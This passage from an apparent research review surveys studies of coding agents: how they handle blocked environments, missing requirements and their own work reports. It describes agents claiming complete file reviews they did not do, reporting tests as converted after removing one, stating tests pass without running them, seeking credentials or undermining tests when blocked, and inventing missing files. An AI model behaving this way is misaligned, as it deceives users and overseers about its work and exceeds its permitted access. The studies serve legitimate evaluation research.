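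The result was also weaker for a second model, Gemma4-31B. Of its 12 flagged runs, 9 failed, compared with 17 of the 31 others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). In 13 of the Gemma runs the agent wrote no reasoning for Sonnet to read, and any method that relies on written doubts will miss such runs.

In the Qwen runs that failed, the first flag came at a median of 84% of the way through, with nine reasoning steps left. A flag this late could still stop an agent from submitting bad work. However, Sonnet placed these flags after reading the whole run, including how it ended. A monitor watching a run in progress would have to recognise the conflict without knowing what happened next, and the study did not test whether one could.

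Thirteen of the 28 failed Qwen runs had no flags, so even if every flag was right, ignored written doubts could account for at most about half of the failures in this small sample. The doubts in the flagged runs may also have been unrelated to the cause of the failure.

### Faults that models explain only when asked

A model may also know enough to find a fault but not apply that knowledge during a review. Vagabond Research's blog post *The Bug That Shipped* describes an informal test in which five models wrote code for ten common situations and then reviewed it, in 3,000 trials. The models raised the fault that the blogger had in mind in 13% of reviews, but explained it every time when asked about it directly.

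In one task, the models reviewed a function that repeats a failed request after waiting one second, then two, then four. If many clients fail at about the same time, they all retry together and overload the server again. Codex 5.3 mentioned this problem in 63% of its reviews and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4%. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the function at once, all the models described the problem and recommended adding a random delay.

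The blogger concludes that the models knew about the faults all along, but the question about 1,000 clients supplies the fact that makes the code faulty. The answers therefore show only that the models understand the fault once someone points to it, and they may not have noticed it during the review. Similarly, asking what happens to old customers who don't pay 20% could get the agent in the invoice case to explain its mistake, but only someone who already suspected the problem would ask.

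In another example, a function loaded an entire database table into memory, but the model's review praised it for reading the table row by row. The model could see the code and still missed the fault, which is harder to explain by a missing hint. The post quotes this review but gives no figure for how often such mistakes occurred.

A fairer test would ask models the same leading questions about code that already has the fix. If the models still described the fault, their perfect score would partly reflect a willingness to agree with the question. It would also help to compare an open review with a prompt that asks for faults without naming one. Kaddour and colleagues gave their reviewers a bug-finding instruction of this kind, and it mostly made GPT-5.2-Codex more critical of both good and bad patches.

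## Whether agents stop and report when the evidence shows they are blocked

An agent may have little reason to doubt a patch with a hidden bug, because the patch can look finished. But an agent that can't save any files gets error messages showing that it can't do the job. Chen and colleagues created situations like this for ImpasseBench, the benchmark they used to measure the "evidence-action gap".

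### Twelve faults

The researchers took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python repositories and introduced faults into the agent's environment. The agent could run commands, edit files and end the run with a completion tool, which let it mark its work as unverified and explain why. The limit of 80 steps per run was ample for normal work, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or only a temporary one finished within it.

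| Group | Faults | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Persistent barriers** | Read-only filesystem; no space to write; source files it can't read; source files it can't change; a missing package; a sandbox (the isolated environment that runs its commands) that stops responding early on | Check for a permitted fix, then report that it needs outside help |
| **Verification limits** | Tests it can't read; a damaged Python installation; a sandbox that stops responding after the agent has edited the code | Save the useful changes and say that they are untested |
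| **Temporary faults** | A Git command that fails once; a sandbox that fails twice and recovers | Try again and carry on |
| **Task mismatch** | The reported bug is already gone | Check, and report the mismatch |

No single habit works for all four groups. An agent that asks for help at the first error fails the cases with temporary faults, and one that never stops fails those with persistent barriers.

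### When the evidence is sufficient

An agent that gives up at the first error and one that uses all 80 steps both fail the task, so the final result can't show which of them stopped too early and which too late. A fixed deadline doesn't help, because one agent may meet the fault on its second command and another on its twentieth. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote a rule for each fault and applied it automatically to the recorded commands and outputs. For most faults, the evidence becomes sufficient at step t*, the first step by which three conditions hold:

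1. The agent has seen at least k failures in a row, where k depends on the fault.
2. The output has revealed the cause.
3. If the fault calls for a particular recovery attempt, that attempt has failed.

Suppose an agent can read a source folder but not change it, because the folder belongs to the computer's administrator account. The rule requires a refused edit and either a file listing that shows who owns the folder or a refused attempt to change its permissions. The agent then has good evidence that it needs someone with administrator rights. A refused edit alone is not enough, because the agent might be able to restore its own access. For a missing package, the agent must see the import fail and then try and fail to install the package.

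An agent makes a premature handoff if it stops before t* at a persistent barrier or gives up on a temporary fault without retrying. It over-persists if it keeps issuing fruitless commands after t* at a persistent barrier.

The rule is less convincing when the sandbox stops responding. In that case it requires three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version of the fault gives the same error twice and then clears. The agent doesn't know this, and a real outage might well clear on the fourth try. Chen and colleagues describe such thresholds as experimental rules, not universal limits on useful retries.

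In one run with the protected source folder, Gemini 3.5 Flash was repairing sqlparse, a library that reads database queries. The paper's list of recorded cases puts t* at step 13, but its opening illustration of the same run puts it at step 5. Counting from step 13, the agent made 67 more calls before it ran out of steps.

### What agents did next

This October 2026 study tested eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, two sizes of Qwen3-Coder, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't cover newer and stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

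When barriers were persistent, agents gathered enough evidence to show they were blocked in 98.6% of runs, at about step 7.5 on average. They then made another 38.9 calls on average. Only 20.3% of runs ended within ten steps of the agent gathering that evidence, and 34.0% used the whole budget.

The researchers then repeated every run with an escalation tool. Calling it ends the run and files a ticket that describes the blocker, the evidence, the attempted fixes and the help the agent needs. With the tool, the share of runs that used up the budget fell to 6.7%, and the average number of further calls fell to 17.5. The table shows how much these results varied between models.

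| Model | Ran out of budget, without → with the tool | Calls after the evidence, without the tool | Change in calls with the tool | Runs that ended in a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 0% → 0% | 10.5 | −8.9 | 93.7% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0% → 0% | 11.1 | −6.8 | 90.8% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 40.5% → 0.5% | 56.2 | −42.4 | 93.7% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 48.8% → 12.2% | 59.5 | −30.4 | 82.0% |
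| **Kimi K2.5** | 87.1% → 13.8% | 67.9 | −45.0 | 82.0% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 90.4% → 25.8% | 66.0 | −30.4 | 68.9% |
| **Qwen3-Coder 480B** | 0.6% → 0.4% | 21.9 | −4.2 | 49.4% |
| **Qwen3-Coder 30B** | 0.6% → 0% | 14.6 | −0.9 | 19.7% |

Four of the eight models account for nearly all the exhausted budgets, so the average of 34.0% doesn't describe any of the models well. Coding ability also doesn't predict which models stop. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved the fewest tasks when nothing was blocked (43.1%), but without the escalation tool it ended 96.5% of its blocked runs by marking the work as unverified. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 59.8% of the unblocked tasks but ended only 3.3% of its blocked runs that way.

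Some agents also made requests that the researchers classed as unsafe because the requests sought access to credentials or undermined existing tests. The figures here include requests that the system refused. Without the escalation tool, unsafe requests appeared in 18.0% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's runs at persistent barriers, 4.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 4.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 3.3% of Kimi's and under 1% of the other models'. Across all eight models, the tool cut the share of runs with an unsafe request after t* from 3.89% to 0.68%.

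Every unsafe request at a persistent barrier came after t*. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent has little reason to look for a way around a barrier before finding one, and most of a long run comes after t* anyway. Chen and colleagues also note that runs with the tool are shorter, which gives agents fewer chances to make such requests. The tool clearly reduced the number of runs with unsafe behaviour, but it may not have made an agent less likely to behave unsafely at a given step.

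### Stopping too early

The tool made the outcome worse in a few runs where the fault was temporary. The sandbox failed twice and then recovered in 816 runs with the tool. In ten of these, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi, the agent asked for help instead of retrying. It had written no code in any of the ten, so all of them failed the hidden tests.

All ten agents first hit the error while using the editing tool. Terra gave up in 9 of the 15 runs where the editing tool failed first, and in none of the 87 where a shell command failed first. In fourteen other runs where the editing tool failed first, Terra and Kimi kept working. All fourteen runs produced a patch, and eight passed the tests. In ten of the fourteen, the agent made its changes through shell commands and never went back to the editing tool, so advising agents only to retry the same tool would be too narrow.

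Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7% with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Ten bad handoffs are few compared with the hundreds of exhausted budgets the tool prevented, but Terra had never exhausted its budget even without the tool. For a model like that, the benefit is about nine fewer wasted calls per blocked run, which a team would have to weigh against the occasional abandoned task.

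The tool also helped in some runs where the agent couldn't test its work. When the sandbox stopped responding after an edit, the share of runs that ended appropriately rose from 78.8% to 97.9%. The share hardly changed when the tests were unreadable (12.1% to 14.8%) or the Python installation was damaged (37.3% to 37.1%). The tool also made little difference when the reported bug was already gone. Agents without it pointed out the mismatch between the report and the code and left the code alone in 10.7% of runs, while agents with it did this or asked for help in 11.5%.

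### Failing to understand or failing to act

The mark t* shows when the output met the researchers' rule, not when the agent understood that it was blocked. An agent that carries on after t* could therefore have failed to notice the block (a failure of monitoring) or noticed it and failed to stop (a failure of control).

The calls are only weak evidence of whether an agent was retrying in case the fault cleared or looking for another route. When the sandbox stopped responding early, 79.3% of Kimi's calls after t* exactly repeated an earlier one, which looks like retrying. Only 5.9% of Haiku's did, which looks more like a search for another route.

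The effect of the escalation tool doesn't settle the question either, because the tool came with instructions that allowed agents to hand the task over and told them to do so for persistent infrastructure problems they couldn't resolve. Agents may have improved because they were allowed to stop, rather than because they were better at noticing they were stuck. The instructions could also have helped agents recognise that they were stuck, by describing the kind of problem that calls for help. The researchers did not test the tool and the instructions separately.

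Chen and colleagues argue that agents could already stop honestly without the tool by marking their work as unverified. But they would still have to call the completion tool, which signals that they consider the task finished. An agent that hasn't been able to change any code may not see that as an honest way to stop.

The timing of the evidence fits the permission reading. Agents reached t* after an average of 7.51 steps without the tool and 7.52 with it, so they seem to have investigated the fault in much the same way in both cases, then stopped sooner when they had the tool. This would happen if they had understood the problem all along, but also if the instructions changed what they concluded from the same evidence.

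### A reminder drawn from the agent's own record

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder 30B, the model that had used the escalation tool least, 102 new tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The tool was available in every run. In half the runs, the harness checked the tool output for patterns such as a refused edit, administrator ownership and a refused permission change, all for the same file. When it found one, it added a message that listed these observations and suggested reviewing what work was still possible. It also supplied a ticket template with the error messages and attempted fixes already filled in. The agent could still continue working.

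When the agent asked for help, a script repaired the environment and let it continue with its remaining steps. Across five persistent barriers, the agent asked for help in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3%, and 21.8% of runs ended in a successful repair, up from 7.6%.

| Fault (102 runs in each condition) | Asked for help, without → with reminders | Repaired the bug, without → with reminders |
|---|---|---|
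| **Source files it can't change** | 4 → 79 | 2 → 43 |
| **Source files it can't read** | 12 → 51 | 4 → 26 |
| **Read-only filesystem** | 2 → 14 | 0 → 7 |
| **No space to write** | 3 → 14 | 1 → 9 |
| **Sandbox stops responding early** | 62 → 59 | 32 → 26 |

The harness never sends a reminder for a sandbox failure, because repeated connection errors don't show whether an outage will last. For the four faults that can trigger a reminder, successful repairs rose from 7 to 85 out of 408.

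The reminder seems to have helped because the model had not put the separate observations together, or had done so but needed a prompt to act on them. Neither permission nor new information can explain the gain, since the agent had the same permission in both conditions and every observation in the reminder was already in its context. The experiment doesn't show whether the list of observations or the ready-made ticket accounts for most of the gain, and it covers only one, relatively weak model.

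The reminder failed the standard that the researchers had set, before looking at the results, for showing that it does not harm ordinary work. On tasks without a fault, the success rate fell from 50.3% to 49.0%, and the data can't rule out a drop of more than ten points. But no reminder appeared in any of those runs, so the difference must come from randomness in the model's output.

### What the tickets leave out

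Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate whether 3,149 tickets from the main experiment were sufficient for someone to begin the handoff, without telling it which model had written them. It rated 74.1% sufficient and 25.9% partly sufficient.

The tickets nearly always described the blocker (99.7%), the help needed (100.0%) and the condition for resuming (99.6%) in full. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had finished, what remained and what it had tested, so an engineer who receives such a ticket can't tell from it how much of the repair is done.

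Agents that often asked for help did not always ask for it well. Kimi filed a ticket in 82.0% of its blocked runs, but only 52.7% of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B filed far fewer tickets, and 86.9% of them were sufficient.

These ratings call for caution because Terra gave its own tickets the highest score, 92.1%, and no one has compared its ratings with human judgements. Terra also saw only the task and the ticket, so it could judge whether a ticket was informative but not whether it was true.

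The study also does not establish how often agents made false claims about testing. In runs with a lasting fault or none at all, agents marked their work as verified 5,674 times. The researchers confirmed 37 of these claims, contradicted 17 and left the rest unresolved.

### Reviews that claim more than the agent read

To compare an agent's reports with its actions, researchers need a claim that they can check mechanically. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) uses the claim to have read a file. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release decision, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next round of work. The prompts ask the agent to review a large set of files, write a one-page brief and report how it scoped its review.

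Unlike the agents in ImpasseBench, these agents were not blocked. All the files fit into every model's context window. The standard was also lenient, since a file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent misled the user, either by claiming a complete review (52.8%) or by not mentioning the unread files (27.5%). The table gives the figures for each model.

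| Model | Read from every file | Incomplete: claimed full review | Incomplete: hid the gap | Incomplete: admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
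| **Grok 4.6** | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| **GLM-5.3** | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| **GLM-5.3-Flash** | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Gemini refused the three code reviews, so its figures cover only 40 runs, compared with 100 for each of the others.

In blocked runs without the escalation tool, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra named the fault and cited evidence for it in 80% and 89% of their final reports, respectively. In OverclaimBench, the same models admitted only 5% and 10% of their incomplete reviews. In the tickets, agents also described the blocker thoroughly but their own work less well. An agent that reliably reports an outside obstacle may therefore still fail to report that it skipped part of the job.

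Training may contribute to this. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reported that it reduced false claims by o3, an earlier model, through training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. If OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models similarly, the models may have learned to report tasks they can't do but not work they chose not to do. Neither study tests this.

Agents that skipped files missed more of the defects the researchers had planted, such as stored card numbers and a fraud alarm that triggered no action. Agents missed 58.2% of the defects when they falsely claimed a complete review and 76.8% when they admitted a gap, compared with 32.4% when they had read from every file. When agents admitted a gap, their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

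In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. A user would still be better off, because the share of all reviews that were misleading fell from 46% to about 31%.

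These rates shouldn't be read as typical of coding agents. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model family.

### Whether the models know

OverclaimBench cannot show whether a model knows that its report is misleading. Smyth and colleagues deliberately define overclaiming without reference to intent, as reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. That record is in the agent's context, so the agent could correct the claim without new information, but it may write "I reviewed all 240 proofs" without checking the record.

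Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, both based on training. One is that graders reward reports that look complete and may even score honest admissions lower, so models learn to make their work look complete. The other is that the training tasks were easy enough for models to do everything they reported, so they never learned to distinguish doing the work from saying it was done. That difference appears only when the work becomes long and tedious. Under either explanation, a model could make a false claim without knowing it is false.

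Some of the false reports look more like mistakes than concealment. When the researchers gave a model a single file with a flawed proof, it sometimes approved the proof, restated the flawed step in its correct form, and claimed to have checked every line. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the written proof.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done. But it had put the changes on a new branch in the main repository, while the user's request concerned a branch in a contributor's copy. This could also be an honest mistake, since the work was real and the agent may have misunderstood where the changes had to go.

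In other cases the relevant fact does appear in the agent's reasoning. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent whose task was to update a set of tests. Its reasoning mentions "one test that I removed" because it was failing, but its summary lists the tests as converted, with a tick. This is the clearest example here of an unused signal, since the agent had written down the fact it should have reported. The reasoning doesn't show a decision to deceive. The agent then wrote that most of the core functionality remains intact, so it may have considered the removal too minor to report.

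Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 80.4% in OverclaimBench, because Zhang counted only severe cases across all kinds of work, while Smyth and colleagues counted any undisclosed gap in reviews that were already incomplete.

### What everyday summaries cover

A developer may learn little about how an agent worked from even an accurate summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, in their own repositories. On average, an agent mentioned 9.4% of its actions in its final report. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

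A report can reasonably leave out many actions, since few developers want a list of every file the agent opened. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The more worrying result is that developers can tell almost nothing about whether the work went well from how much a report omits. Reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in sessions where the developer kept it.

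When an agent followed its plan, its report also matched its actions, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. This could hide the moment when an agent got lost and improvised. However, the comparison reduces plans, actions and reports to sequences of steps, each labelled as one of six broad types such as "read" or "write", so it can't show that any particular report was false.

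Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the claims were false, but their method proved unreliable. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the recorded actions supported the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, then judged 99 of those claims by hand. The model rated 67% of the 99 as supported, compared with 36% by hand. The two sets of judgments agreed on only 56% of the claims, a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

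They therefore conclude only that the true share of all claims that were unsupported is probably higher than the model's estimate of 35.3%. One claim they rejected by hand was "All tests pass," made by an agent that had searched the test files but never run them.

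## Whether agents notice that information is missing

The blocked agents in ImpasseBench had error messages to work from. An agent that is missing a requirement often has none, because code built on a guess can compile, run and pass every test the agent can see. In the invoice case, the guess stopped the crash, which was the only visible sign of a problem.

To notice such a gap, an agent has to compare what it knows with what the task needs, but it has no list of what the task needs. It can also fill many gaps with plausible material from its training, and different models may go wrong in the same way. Mohammadi and colleagues renamed everything in Pydantic, a popular Python library, and asked seven families of models to update a program for a new version of the library. The models could not see the repository. In 66 of 70 trials, their code passed exactly the same 24 of 79 tests. A second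 model may therefore not help expose what the first one lacked.

### Gaps that surface during the work

In April 2026, Trinh and colleagues released HIL-BENCH, which tests whether agents notice gaps and ask about them. It has 150 software tasks adapted from SWE-bench Pro and 150 tasks that require a SQL database query. Annotators built three to five blockers into each task, 1,131 in total.

| Kind of blocker | Share | Example |
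|---|---|---|
| **Missing information** | 42% | A query must count "quick pit stops", but nothing says how quick they have to be. |
| **Ambiguous request** | 36% | A query concerns the "early days of the platform", which could mean almost any period. |
| **Contradictory information** | 22% | A request asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. |

The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. A language model compares each question with the hidden list of blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the agent receives the missing fact. Otherwise, it receives "irrelevant question".

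Most of the blockers don't appear in the task description. Trinh and colleagues checked this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks without access to the databases or the business documents. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore. Losing access affected contradictions least, because both conflicting statements often appear in the description. An agent that asks all its questions before exploring will therefore miss most blockers.

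### Scoring the questions

Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking fifty questions. Its recall is 80%, but only four of the fifty questions were relevant, so its precision is 8%. Then

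Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) ≈ 0.145.

The ordinary average of 8% and 80% is 44%, which would make asking the user far too many questions seem reasonable. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with four questions would score 0.89.

That agent would still fail the task, because a correct solution requires all five facts. Another agent might learn all five but also ask five unnecessary questions. It could pass the task, but its Ask-F1 would be only 0.67. Ask-F1 measures how efficiently an agent asks questions, so an agent with a higher score isn't always more useful.

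### What happened when agents had to ask

Trinh and colleagues tested four models with and without the missing facts in the prompt. Each model had three attempts at a task and passed if any attempt succeeded.

| Tasks and model | Passed with all facts supplied | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software: GPT-5.3-Codex** | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
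| **Software: GPT-5.4** | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| **Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| **Software: Claude Opus 4.6** | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| **SQL: GPT-5.3-Codex** | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **SQL: GPT-5.4** | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| **SQL: Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
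| **SQL: Claude Opus 4.6** | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

The paper's discussion gives the best results with questions as 12% for software and 38% for SQL, but the full leaderboard matches the table instead.

The pass rates make the agents look worse at noticing gaps than they are. Opus found about 35% of the blockers in software tasks. If its chance of finding each blocker were independent of the others, it would find all four in a typical task in only 1.5% of attempts (0.35⁴), and its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts would be about 4%. In SQL tasks, where it found 61% of the blockers, the same calculation gives 14% for one attempt and 36% for three, close to the 39.3% it achieved. Most of the drop in pass rates can therefore come from needing several missing facts at once.

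Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents have more trouble noticing missing information in software tasks because general engineering practice offers a default for almost everything. A database query about "overcrowded" schools has no such default, so the gap is easier to notice.

The results also depend heavily on the model version. On the leaderboard, GPT-5.4 passed 1% of the software tasks and found 27% of their blockers, while GPT-5.5 passed 32% and found 55%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15%, up from 9% for Opus 4.6, but found no more blockers. The leaderboard does not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

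### Three patterns of failure

Trinh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 classify more than 3,600 failed runs, and describe a typical pattern for each model family.

The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that information was missing. They asked fewer than two questions per task on average, and having someone to ask barely changed how they failed. In one run, the business documents stated that a column called economic_resilience did not exist in the production database. GPT-5.4 decided that the column represented "stable economic conditions" and used it in its query. This pattern fits an agent that lacks a sense of confusion, although the models' activations could still contain a signal of confusion that they didn't express.

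Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway, though the evidence comes from few cases. Of 20 SQL runs in which the agent pursued the wrong goal, invented something or knowingly submitted bad work, nine were of the last kind. The agent had nobody to ask in those runs, which makes submitting easier to excuse, but the count was still eight out of 20 when it could ask. Neither deficit explains these runs, because the agent noticed the problem and judged the result correctly. It failed at control, since it did not act on what its monitoring had correctly detected.

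Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task on SQL tasks, but they were broad and only about a third were relevant. It also judged faulty reasoning to be sound in 24% of 99 failures, the highest share of any model compared. The agent seems to detect that something is missing, but too vaguely to ask a good question, and it then doesn't recognise that its answer is wrong.

Trinh and colleagues describe these patterns as stable properties of the models, but the software results only partly support this. On those tasks, they found no run in which a model stated that the task was infeasible, and Claude's questions, not Gemini's, were least often relevant. A team can't count on Claude to express doubts in software work just because it did so on database queries.

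### Training a model to ask

The same researchers then trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. Each question earned 0.3 points if it targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the run, the model also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found, but nothing for solving the task.

They trained one version on 120 software tasks and another on 120 SQL tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and pass rate all improved on the kind of task used in training. Each version also asked better questions on the other kind of task, though these gains were smaller. With 30 test tasks, one extra success raises the pass rate by more than three points, so the direction of the results matters more than their size.

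Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. The transfer supports this, since habits specific to SQL wouldn't help with a software repository. But every task in the benchmark contains at least three blockers, so a model could also learn that there is always something to ask about. The reward encourages this. Considering only the points for the question itself, with p as the chance that it is relevant, asking pays when

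0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0,

which means when p is above 25%. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one adds another 0.25 at the end, and the threshold falls to about 15%. Few developers would welcome a colleague whose questions miss the point five times out of six. Testing the trained model on tasks with no gaps would show whether it has also learned when to keep quiet.

### Vague bug reports

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Underspecificity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tasks with and without missing information. GPT-4o shortened each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, keeping technical terms but dropping details such as code and error messages. Agents received either the full issue or the short version, and could question a simulated user who had the full text. The table shows how often they asked questions under a neutral instruction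 and a strong one. The neutral instruction said they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one said that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Neutral: short issues | Neutral: full issues | Strong: short issues | Strong: full issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.5** | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| **Claude Haiku 3.5** | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
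| **Qwen 3 Coder** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V2** | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |

Under the strong instruction, Llama asked about nearly every issue, complete or not, so a high rate of asking is little evidence that a model notices missing information. Of these models, only Sonnet 4 under the strong instruction asked about most of the short issues and hardly any of the full ones. All of the models are from 2025 or earlier.

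The benchmark, *Ambig-SWE*, makes detection easier because its short issues differ so much in length and style from the full ones that an agent could tell them apart without working out what is missing. It also makes detection harder by counting only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that discovered a gap only after reading the code counted as having missed it.

In a separate experiment, the instructions required agents to ask questions. All six models then solved significantly more of the short issues, up to 74% more than without asking. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, and Llama 54%. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which people who report bugs often don't know. But Sonnet 4 got that information for only 12% of the issues, so it can't account for most of the gain.

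Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question when it had the choice, even when told that asking was critical. When it had to ask, it drew more information from the user than any other model and solved more issues. So it could work out what to ask, but didn't treat missing information as a reason to stop and ask. It asked about six questions per issue, while Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from four because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

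*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) also found that models do much better when their job is to find missing information. The researchers removed technical requirements from short, self-contained programming problems and had models respond with questions. The best model, GPT-5-Coder, covered about two thirds of the missing requirements in its first questions and had recovered 95% by the end of a dialogue. These problems have no repository to explore, so the task is more like reviewing a specification than implementing it.

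### Filling the gap or reporting it

In the experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues, the gap was most obvious when they removed all eight values, each stored in its own file. Opus reported the problem in every run, Fable in six of eight, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. GPT-5 reported it in none of its runs, and GLM-5.2 in none of six.

The four Claude models all ran in Claude Code, so the range from eight reports to one must come from differences between the models or from chance. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 ran in other harnesses, which may be part of why they made no reports. Haiku's rate was still low in a further 96 runs, at 13.5%.

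When agents did not mention that information was missing, some made up a value or left a placeholder, and Haiku created the missing file in three of its eight runs. Creating the file is worse than guessing in the code, because anyone who checks the code later will find a file that appears to confirm it.

Each missing value caused only the four tests that depended on it to fail. An agent that notices a gap can therefore complete the parts of the task that don't depend on the missing fact and report the part that does, instead of guessing or abandoning the whole task.

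A wrong fact can hide a gap in an agent's information even better than a guess can. Mohammadi and colleagues also gave agents a written coding standard that contradicted working code in the same repository. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the document on every disputed point. That is often reasonable, since teams write standards for people to follow. But the agents still followed the document when it required the worse practice, such as calculating money with floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. They chose the better practice every time with a correct standard, 33% of the time with no standard (by imitating the code), and never with an outdated standard.

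### Ambiguous and absent information

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compares instructions that are open to several readings with instructions that are missing. It adapts 48 command-line and office tasks and includes seven versions of each. One version is complete, and in the other six the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) are either ambiguous or missing. For example, the complete version of one task asks for a count of the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file without saying what to produce.

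Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, worked on the tasks in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete version.

| Version | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
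|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| **Goal ambiguous** | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| **Goal missing** | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| **Context ambiguous** | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| **Context missing** | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| **Constraints ambiguous** | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| **Constraints missing** | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

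Missing information did more damage than ambiguous information in all three categories, as one would expect, since an ambiguous instruction still narrows the options. For goals, the estimated effect of answers reverses this order, adding 24 points when the goal was missing and fewer than seven when it was ambiguous. A 24-point gain requires agents to have asked in at least 24% of the runs with a missing goal. Agents seem less likely to stop and ask when the goal is ambiguous, because they have something to act on.

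Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) noticed a similar effect in *LHAW* when they removed information from tasks in different ways. Vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the phrase could make the gap easier to recognise.

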